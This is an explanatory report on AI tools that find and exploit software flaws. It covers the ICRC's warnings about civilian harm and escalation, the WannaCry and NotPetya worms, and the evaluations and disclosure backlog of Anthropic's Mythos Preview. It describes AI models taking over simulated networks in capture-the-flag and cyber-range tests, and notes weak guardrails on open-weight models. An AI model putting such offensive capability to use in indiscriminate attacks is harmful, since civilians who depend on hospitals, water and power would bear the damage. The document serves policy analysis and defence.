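# AI tools that find and exploit software flaws, and the risks of indiscriminate attacks and escalation

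## The Red Cross warning and the terms behind it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that artificial intelligence is making cyberattacks in wartime more dangerous for civilians. AI systems can now find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, a job that used to need trained specialists. The ICRC believes this raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks, incidental damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation, especially where digital systems are complex and connected. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and other treaties, states gave it the task of protecting and assisting people in armed conflict. It has also helped to develop international humanitarian law, or the law of war, which limits how warring parties may fight.

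### How the wording changed

The warning appears in nearly its present form in the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of 11 April 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, and the ICRC named the three uses that worried it most: autonomous weapons, systems that advise commanders, and AI in cyber operations, which it calls "ICT activities" (for information and communications technology). In a short passage on cyber operations, the ICRC wrote that AI tools can identify new flaws and develop attacks that use them, or carry out harmful operations on their own, and that it was concerned this "could increase" the risks. A footnote cites the ICRC's 2024 report on the challenges facing the law of war, so the forecast predates the AI models of 2026.

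Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, repeated the warning at the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025, but without the "could". In the written text of her statement, the ICRC's *UN Security Council*, the ability to find and exploit new flaws "increases" the risk. She also gave a reason to distrust promises of precision. Promoters of chemical weapons in the First World War presented them as more benign than artillery, and promoters of blinding lasers in the 1980s called them less lethal than bullets. According to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, Droege left out the words about complex and interconnected environments when she spoke. She was probably short of time, since she trimmed the rest of the speech too. Those words are a large part of the argument, because an attack on an isolated computer has few ways of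 reaching anyone else.

The fullest version of the warning is the ICRC's *Preventing ICT threats to civilian populations in times of armed conflict* (2026), a July working paper for the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on cyber security. The ICRC had earlier warned about what AI might do, but this paper describes what some tools already do. They can perform complex tasks at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to causing the final effect. State operators and civilian hackers are building them into their work. The ICRC uses "civilian hackers" to mean people or groups whose conduct no state is responsible for. Security analysts cited in the paper have counted dozens of such groups taking part in wars between states since 2022. Many of their members do not know the law of war or ignore it.

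The working paper also notes that some advanced AI tools are generally available and have weak "guardrails", the measures that should stop a model from helping with an attack. This makes it more likely that such abilities will reach people who disregard the law. Guardrails are a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the maker cannot monitor or stop their use.

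The ICRC returned to cautious wording about the harm itself, saying that AI "may heighten" the risks, which fits its evidence. The working paper describes cyber operations in recent wars that cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted banking, transport and water supply, but the ICRC does not attribute any of them to AI. It also concedes that cyber capabilities can let a belligerent reach its aims without necessarily hurting civilians or causing physical damage. A better tool might help a careful attacker aim better. The history Droege cites is a reason to doubt that armies will use AI this way, but it doesn't settle the question because, unlike gas or lasers, software can copy itself and can have limits written into it.

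The ICRC returned to the subject in *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement of 22 July that asked states to consider whether existing law offers enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools. It followed this with *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on AI and cyber operations in armed conflict, in October and *The protection of civilian critical infrastructure from ICT threats during armed conflict* (2026) in December.

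### Three harms that can occur separately

Under the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot aim it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Incidental harm is harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on something else. Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. The ICRC lists all three in a single sentence, and a bad enough incident could involve them all, but each can occur without the others.

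Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, are at war, and Norland's cyber unit wants to disable the computers of a Sudland ammunition depot. The unit releases a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further action by its author. The unit cannot control where the worm spreads. By luck, a programming error stops it after it has reached only the depot and two barracks. The attack is still indiscriminate, even though no civilian loses anything and Sudland only has to replace the machines.

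Now suppose the unit breaks into only the depot's computers and nothing spreads. Those computers also run the pumps of the next village, which goes without water for two days. Norland hit the military target it aimed at, but the village still suffered incidental harm.

Or suppose the unit enters the depot's network and breaks nothing, but Sudland's engineers notice the intrusion. Because the depot holds missiles, Sudland's generals take the break-in for the start of a larger assault and bomb Norland's airfields that night. The operation was precise and harmed no civilians, but it escalated the war.

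So evidence for one of these harms is often no evidence for another. A count of infected computers measures how far an attack spread, but it is weak evidence of what the attacker was targeting and no evidence of whether the conflict escalated.

Escalation is also the harm that the ICRC explains least. In the part of its April 2025 submission on systems that advise commanders, the ICRC observed that faster military operations increase the risk of miscalculation. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, similarly argued in the United Nations debate that an incident involving AI could easily create misunderstandings between states, and miscalculations that lead to open conflict. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that AI shortens the time for decisions and so narrows the window for diplomacy, according to *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, the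 United Nations' summary of the debate's first day. He was thinking more of missiles and autonomous munitions than of cyber operations. All three accounts of escalation are plausible, but none of the three speakers pointed to a cyberattack that had started such a process.

Opportunistic attacks differ from indiscriminate ones. Many attackers are opportunistic, meaning that they attack whichever systems are open to them, whoever owns them. For example, a criminal gang may scan the internet for badly protected machines and break into the ones it finds. Its list of victims can look random, but it may aim each break-in at one particular machine and know whose it is. "Indiscriminate" is a legal term for attacks in armed conflict and concerns how they are aimed and controlled. It doesn't apply to a gang working in peacetime. A wartime hacker who picks a hospital as a target commits a different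 wrong, that of deliberately attacking a protected object. An army that releases a worm it can't steer against one named enemy base is not opportunistic, but its attack may well be indiscriminate.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not allow. For example, a program that engineers use to log in to their employer's machines from home might have one. Several thousand companies might run that program, including a few water suppliers.

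People first have to find a flaw, either by reading code or by feeding a program strange inputs until it misbehaves, and both take patience and training. An AI model can read code much faster than a person can. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools and acting on the results, can also test whether a suspected flaw is real. AI therefore reduces the time and skill anyone needs to find flaws. Until there is a patch, a software update that repairs the flaw, the flaw is called a zero-day, and even the most diligent user has no update to install.

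A flaw does no harm until someone writes an exploit, the code or procedure that makes use of it. Writing a reliable exploit can take more expertise than finding the flaw. AI help with this step therefore speeds up experts and also lets more people carry out attacks. The second effect is the point of the ICRC's remarks on civilian hackers.

The attacker then works out which organisations run the program, gets into one of them, finds out what the machines there do, and steals, locks or breaks something. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review from the American science academies, describes how AI can reduce the steps and time needed to scout targets, find flaws and deceive employees. AI agents may also probe very large numbers of systems and change tactics at machine speed. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* suggests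 that AI could alter the nature and severity of cyberattacks as well as their scale.

Meanwhile the program's maker may learn of the flaw, from a researcher or a victim, and write a patch. AI can speed this up too. Once the maker has disclosed and patched the flaw, it becomes an n-day, a known vulnerability that remains open on every machine whose owner has not yet updated. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one, then try to write an exploit before people install the update. AI helps the people writing exploits more than it helps those installing updates.

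Installing a patch is slow because someone has to test it, find a time when the system can stop, and deal with whatever the patch breaks. These delays have little to do with intelligence. The National Academies list patch deployment among the defensive jobs that are hardest to speed up, along with checking alerts and coordinating a response, because these jobs need agreement across teams and a mistake can interrupt the organisation's own work. The delay is worst in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and generators. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly controls such a process, may have to run day and night, so its owner cannot restart it whenever a patch is ready.

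The National Academies infer from this imbalance that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. They think it may favour defenders later, given sustained investment. Both are expert judgements, and the National Academies acknowledge in the same review that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities. The inference also depends on who finds the flaw. If the maker's own AI finds it first and the maker ships the repair before anyone else looks, the attacker's gains at the earlier steps give no advantage against customers who update in time.

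### How one attack reaches many victims

The ICRC does not explain in its warning what it means by an interconnected environment. At least three kinds of connection matter, and harm spreads differently through each.

The simplest case is many machines running the same software. An exploit that works on one copy of the imagined login program works on every unpatched copy, so the attacker only has to develop it once. Worms spread this way, without anyone having to choose the victims. The ICRC's *2026 ECOSOC HAS Panel 2 remarks* (2026), made to the UN's Economic and Social Council, warn that malware (malicious software) can spread around the globe instantly and reach health and water systems, whether deliberately or by mistake. "Instantly" is too strong, since even a fast worm needs machines that are switched on, reachable and still vulnerable.

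Trusted links between organisations give attackers another route. For example, a supplier may send updates that its customers install without inspecting them, or a contractor may hold a permanent login to a client's network. An attacker who takes over one end of the link can get into the other, even if the software there has no flaw. NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017, first spread through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. Armies also have such links to civilian firms, from which they rent computing and communications. The ICRC wants states to separate military from civilian infrastructure where feasible, because an attack on a shared data centre would also hit the civilians who depend on it.

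Finally, physical services depend on one another. Water pumps and phone masts need electricity, and hospitals need all of these. An attack whose code never spreads beyond a single power company can therefore cut off a town's water, even if the water supplier has patched all its software. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, ICRC legal adviser Wen Zhou (2026) starts from this dependence and asks how belligerents can spare civilians when essential services rely on the same technologies that are changing warfare. The ICRC includes electricity, finance, health care and humanitarian work among the services that may fail when digital systems do.

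AI affects some of these connections more than others. It can supply exploits for common software faster, and an AI agent inside an unfamiliar network can search for trusted links more quickly than a person would. AI does not make a pump more dependent on the grid, but it can increase the number of attacks that start such a chain of failures.

### What to ask of each case

Whether a real incident supports the ICRC's warning depends first on what AI contributed. Attackers launched worldwide worms in 2017 without AI, so the use of an AI tool in an attack proves little by itself. Investigators need to know whether the tool found the flaw, wrote the exploit, chose the victims or ran the break-in, and whether the same people could have succeeded without it. Often only the AI company or the victim has the records that would show this.

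The next consideration is the gap between an attack's actual victims and its intended targets. A wide gap suggests an indiscriminate attack or incidental harm. If the attacker was an opportunist who would have accepted any victim, there may be no gap, however many victims there were.

In every case so far, something also limited the damage, whether a patch, a barrier between networks, staff who could work the valves by hand, the attacker's restraint, or a bug in the attacker's code. Defenders can build more barriers and train more staff, but they cannot rely on the attacker's code having a bug.

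Escalation can be seen only in how states respond. Governments may protest, impose sanctions, strike back or do nothing visible. If a government does nothing visible, outsiders cannot tell whether it has retaliated in secret or let the matter drop.

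## WannaCry and NotPetya, the worms of 2017

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread around the world in May and June 2017. They are the standard example of exploits harming far more people than the attackers had reason to target. Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for its own operations and failed to keep secret. The people who wrote the worms had no AI that could find flaws or write exploits.

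### The leak of April 2017

The best known of the NSA's exploits was EternalBlue, which used flaws in an old Windows feature for sharing files across a network. It gave an attacker full control of a machine without a password and without the victim clicking on anything. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses the term "elite exploit" for an exploit that has these capabilities and works on very widely used software. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft fixed the flaws.

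The NSA had EternalBlue by 2012 and spied with it for at least five years. Sometime before 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, rejected the criticism at a White House briefing that December. He said the government discloses almost 90 percent of the flaws it finds, and that North Korea had turned this one into a weapon. His answer is weak because the Shadow Brokers had leaked a working exploit, and the NSA warned Microsoft only after losing it.

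### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and displayed a ransom demand. It then searched the local network and random internet addresses for other vulnerable machines and copied itself to them, without anyone choosing the victims. Within about seven hours it had infected some 230,000 computers. According to Bossert, it reached hospitals, schools, businesses and homes in more than 150 countries and hit Russia and China badly. He observed that the distribution of victims reflected how well people had defended themselves and was poor evidence of the attacker's intent.

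The United States and several allies attributed WannaCry to North Korea, but its purpose is less clear. Halstead and Righetti say it was apparently meant to raise money. Bossert doubted this, because victims who paid did not get their files back, and word of that soon stopped others from paying. He concluded that North Korea wanted to cause havoc and that any money was a side benefit. But the same evidence fits a badly made criminal tool. WannaCry could not match a payment to the computer it was for, and its code contained many other errors. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who studied it, suspects it escaped before its creators meant to release it.

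Hutchins also stopped the worm. Before encrypting a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it left the files alone if a site answered. Hutchins registered the address for a small fee on the day of the attack. After that, most newly infected machines kept their files, and the worm spread much more slowly. "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky," Bossert said. Halstead and Righetti call this kill switch accidental, but acknowledge that no outsider knows why it was there. The worm's creators may have wanted some control over its spread, but either way they left the switch where a stranger could use it.

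The best record of the harm to civilians is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the public spending watchdog's report on WannaCry in England. The attack was not aimed at the National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some could not get records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust.

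WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and radiology and blood-testing departments lost the use of equipment. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled appointments with family doctors.

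The attack could easily have been worse. After Hutchins acted, investigators found another 21 trusts with machines contacting his web address. Some of those machines may have belonged to security staff, but others probably carried a worm that no longer locked anything. The attack also began on a Friday, and most family doctors' practices were closed for the weekend. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of practices had installed the necessary patches.

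### NotPetya and the Ukrainian accounting program

NotPetya started with M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms. The attackers broke into the program's supply chain, so its updates carried the worm to customers. Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including those with Microsoft's patch. It showed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. Halstead and Righetti think the demand was probably meant to make the attack look like ordinary crime.

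The United States and Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, which was then fighting in eastern Ukraine. The apparent aim was to damage Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It infected 90 percent of the machines at one bank and nearly all the Windows systems in a group of hospitals.

NotPetya crossed borders through private networks, whereas WannaCry searched the internet for new victims. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and that computer was linked to the rest of the company. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes long shutdowns at Maersk's shipping line and port terminals. Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers (Fortune, 2018). It came close to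 losing all its data, but one crucial backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before.

Other victims included the food company Mondelez and government offices in several countries, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) also lists the delivery firm TNT Express, a large American drug maker and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley went without its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week, and without its administrative systems for almost a month.

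NotPetya probably reached some organisations that did not use M.E.Doc, although Halstead and Righetti write that it could not. It hit a Pennsylvania hospital group, which is an unlikely customer for Ukrainian accounting software and presumably had a trusted link to another infected company. This fits better with The Maritime Executive's account, in which the worm spread uncontrolled between corporate networks.

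Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too. That is poor evidence of innocence, because attackers who cannot control where a worm spreads may well hit their own side. Nobody found a kill switch for NotPetya. The main limit on its spread was its design, which kept it off the open internet, but it still spread beyond Ukraine.

The two worms differ in how far their victims were from their intended targets. If WannaCry's creators were opportunists seeking ransom, they had no particular target. NotPetya's creators apparently did, but their worm also hit a hospital in Pennsylvania, far from that target. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", a political judgement that did not settle whether such a worm is lawful in war.

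### Why the patch did not stop them

Microsoft's patch was almost two months old when WannaCry struck and more than three months old when NotPetya did, but many users take that long or longer to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which about half of users had installed a patch after some 100 days.

Some NHS trusts had not installed the patch when WannaCry struck, although the NHS's digital agency had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected NHS devices could have been patched because they ran Windows 7. But the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on the alerts. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems. Trusts that had merged also struggled to run many different versions of Windows.

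Some machines had no patch to install. About 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. Some of these were inside MRI scanners, which the manufacturers managed and hospital staff could not update. Trusts could have cut such machines off from the rest of the network, though staff would have had to do more work by hand. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls, the barriers between a network and the internet, would have protected even unpatched trusts.

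Patching was a weaker defence against NotPetya than against WannaCry. The worm could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to get into patched ones on the same network. It also first arrived in an update to an accounting program, which exposed the Ukrainian firms that kept the program up to date.

### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage (range $1–4 billion) and NotPetya about $10 billion (range $3–10 billion). Even these ranges depend on a good deal of guesswork.

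The most reliable figures are the losses that individual companies reported. Maersk reported losses of up to $300 million. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* gives $400 million for the FedEx subsidiary (TNT Express) and $500 million for the drug maker. A worldwide total is much harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). It added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine, then compared the sales of their business customers with those of similar firms and estimated that the disruption had cost the customers another $7.3 billion.

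This total could be too high, since a sale that one company lost may have gone to a rival or happened a few months later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti got a lower figure, $2.6 billion, when they started from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

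The number of computers NotPetya infected is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018), an American think tank, put it at about 200,000, while Halstead and Righetti use about 670,000. Their figure derives from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, which he based on the break-ins he had seen.

For WannaCry, they had no worldwide study to work from, so they reached the upper figure of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. They reached the lower figure by scaling up the cost to English hospitals. One published estimate of that cost is £5.9 million. The British health department's estimate for the NHS is £92 million, more than fifteen times as much.

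### The argument for $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti argue that both worms could have done far more harm with modest changes. WannaCry would have kept locking computers without its kill switch. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. NotPetya would have reached many more countries if its developers had let it spread across the internet.

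Halstead and Righetti first estimated the damage by extrapolating WannaCry's growth. The number of infected machines was doubling about every 1.2 hours, so eight more hours would have meant some 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage. Thirteen more hours would have meant 444 million infections and $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti do not believe the larger figures. A worm slows down as it runs out of machines to infect and as defenders disconnect theirs. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. The calculation also assumes that nobody had installed the patch, which is a much bigger change from what happened than removing the kill switch.

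Halstead and Righetti then extrapolated the harm in Ukraine to the whole world. A loss of 0.5 percent of world GDP would have been about $408 billion. If a worm had destroyed 5 percent of the world's computers, the share that a Ukrainian official reported for his country, people would have had to replace 100 million machines at an assumed $500 each. They put the cost at $25 billion, but 100 million times $500 is $50 billion. Finally, they compared their estimates with scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a similar worm spreading by email costs between $85 billion and $193 billion.

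From this, they estimate that a worst-case worm released in 2017 would have caused damage "on the order of $100 billion." This is a reasonable guess, but it rests partly on the same doubtful Ukrainian figures as the estimates of actual damage. It also does not apply directly to the present, because Windows and the tools for detecting worms have improved.

### How governments responded

Governments took months to name the attackers in public. In December 2017 Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation. When a reporter asked about consequences, Bossert said that Trump had already used "just about every lever you can use" against North Korea. Some of the practical response came from Microsoft and Facebook, which had shut down accounts that North Korean hackers were using.

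Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. DW reported that the British government held "specifically the Russian military" responsible. Denmark, Lithuania and Ukraine also issued statements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House promised "international consequences", but the other governments did not. A national security official declined to explain the phrase, telling reporters "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

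In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and officers, citing NotPetya among other operations. That September it sanctioned a North Korean programmer and his employer over WannaCry and other attacks. The European Union first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, against targets that included a North Korean company tied to WannaCry and the Russian military unit behind NotPetya.

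In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The United States has also indicted three North Koreans over WannaCry. Because the six Russians lived in Russia, the charges against them mainly served to publish evidence rather than bring anyone to trial.

No government is known to have responded to either worm with armed force, even though NotPetya disrupted major companies in several NATO countries. Bossert gave one possible reason when a reporter asked whether the United States now treated an attack on American companies as an attack on its government. "That's not the policy right now," he said. Although both worms were very damaging, neither appears to have started the kind of escalation the ICRC fears, and researchers disagree about why cyberattacks so rarely do.

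### How much skill the worms took

Halstead and Righetti believe the exploit was by far the hardest part of each worm to make. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. North Korean hackers had an early version of WannaCry by February 2017, but it had no means of spreading. They released the finished worm four weeks after the NSA's tools leaked. In the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks after 2009, and both came soon after the leak.

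But North Korea and Russia may already have had comparable exploits and preferred to save them for spying. The leaked exploit was losing its value because a patch was already available, so they gave up little by using it in a worm. Russia may even have had the NSA's tools before the public did. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, but either one implies that good exploits were scarce even for states.

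The rest of the work also took effort. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months, depending on how many people worked on it. EternalBlue took 12 to 60 person-months if one to five analysts worked on it for a year. The ranges overlap, so they are weak evidence that the exploit was the harder part. Anyone could download the NSA's tools that April, but no individual or criminal gang is known to have built anything as destructive before most people had patched. Someone released a third worm, EternalRocks, which used seven of the tools, but it carried nothing destructive and its author withdrew it after press attention.

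Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" in a remark quoted on *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. He meant that the NHS could have prevented it with basic precautions, but even an attack that is easy to block can take a state's hackers months to build.

These cases cannot show what AI changes, because the attackers got their exploit in an unusual way, from a leak. Everyone got the same tools on the same day, a month after the patch. An AI system that writes exploits could give a single attacker an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no patch, and might help the attacker avoid mistakes like those in WannaCry. But Microsoft could have used such a system too, and might have found the flaws behind EternalBlue years before the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit.

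## Claude Mythos Preview and the backlog of unrepaired flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find zero-days and write exploits for them with almost no human help, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model is general-purpose, and its skill at breaking software comes from its skill at writing and reasoning about code.

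In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. The people who maintain these programs had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

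Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some might be less careful about who used them. It therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations.

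### What the tests measured

Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its models are powerful, so outside tests are especially useful. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Some are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

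AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

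A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete this range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six.

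Both ranges are easier than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, poorly defended networks once it is inside, but AISI could not be sure about well-defended ones. The result is still worrying for small organisations, many of which have nobody watching their networks.

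AISI also estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is unclear because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

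The research organisation Epoch AI compared the public evidence on finding flaws with the evidence on exploiting them. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, newly published serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled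 out is easier than finding it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. These advantages save people time but are less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The model improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws, and that improvement is more relevant to the ICRC's fear about civilian hackers.

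Other models soon caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI judged it modestly better than Mythos Preview. That month OpenAI updated its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By October, vetted security professionals could apply to use Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with fewer restrictions. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

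### From discovery to repair

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Outside security firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
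| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The first delay is in checking. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. They had checked only about 17 percent of the candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) called this human work the bottleneck. The firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked, but that figure includes real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. It is also poor evidence about the unchecked candidates.

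Many confirmed flaws then wait again before anyone reports them. Of the 6,009 flaws the firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. It sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

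Most of the reported flaws remain unpatched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list in May, quoted early figures from the dashboard showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent. The patched share has since doubled to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports are recent, so some of this backlog is just work in progress.

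The security company VulnCheck gives a much bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity. The count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that shows the status of each flaw. Only 217 entries were marked fixed on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, and 193 were still waiting to be sent. The remaining entries were duplicates or flaws Anthropic had withdrawn. Since early September, Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws, while the ledger had gained just 15 fixes.

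Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", but he makes it look worse than it is by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which include flaws that maintainers could not repair because nobody had told them. The German technology site KIberblick checked his figures against the dashboard. Its *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 are part of the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, so 629 is the better count of repairs. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its products.

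Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. Other tools had already searched curl for flaws, so its rejection rate is probably higher than most projects'. But even a false report takes up an unpaid maintainer's time. Since late October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because it receives so many reports from all sources.

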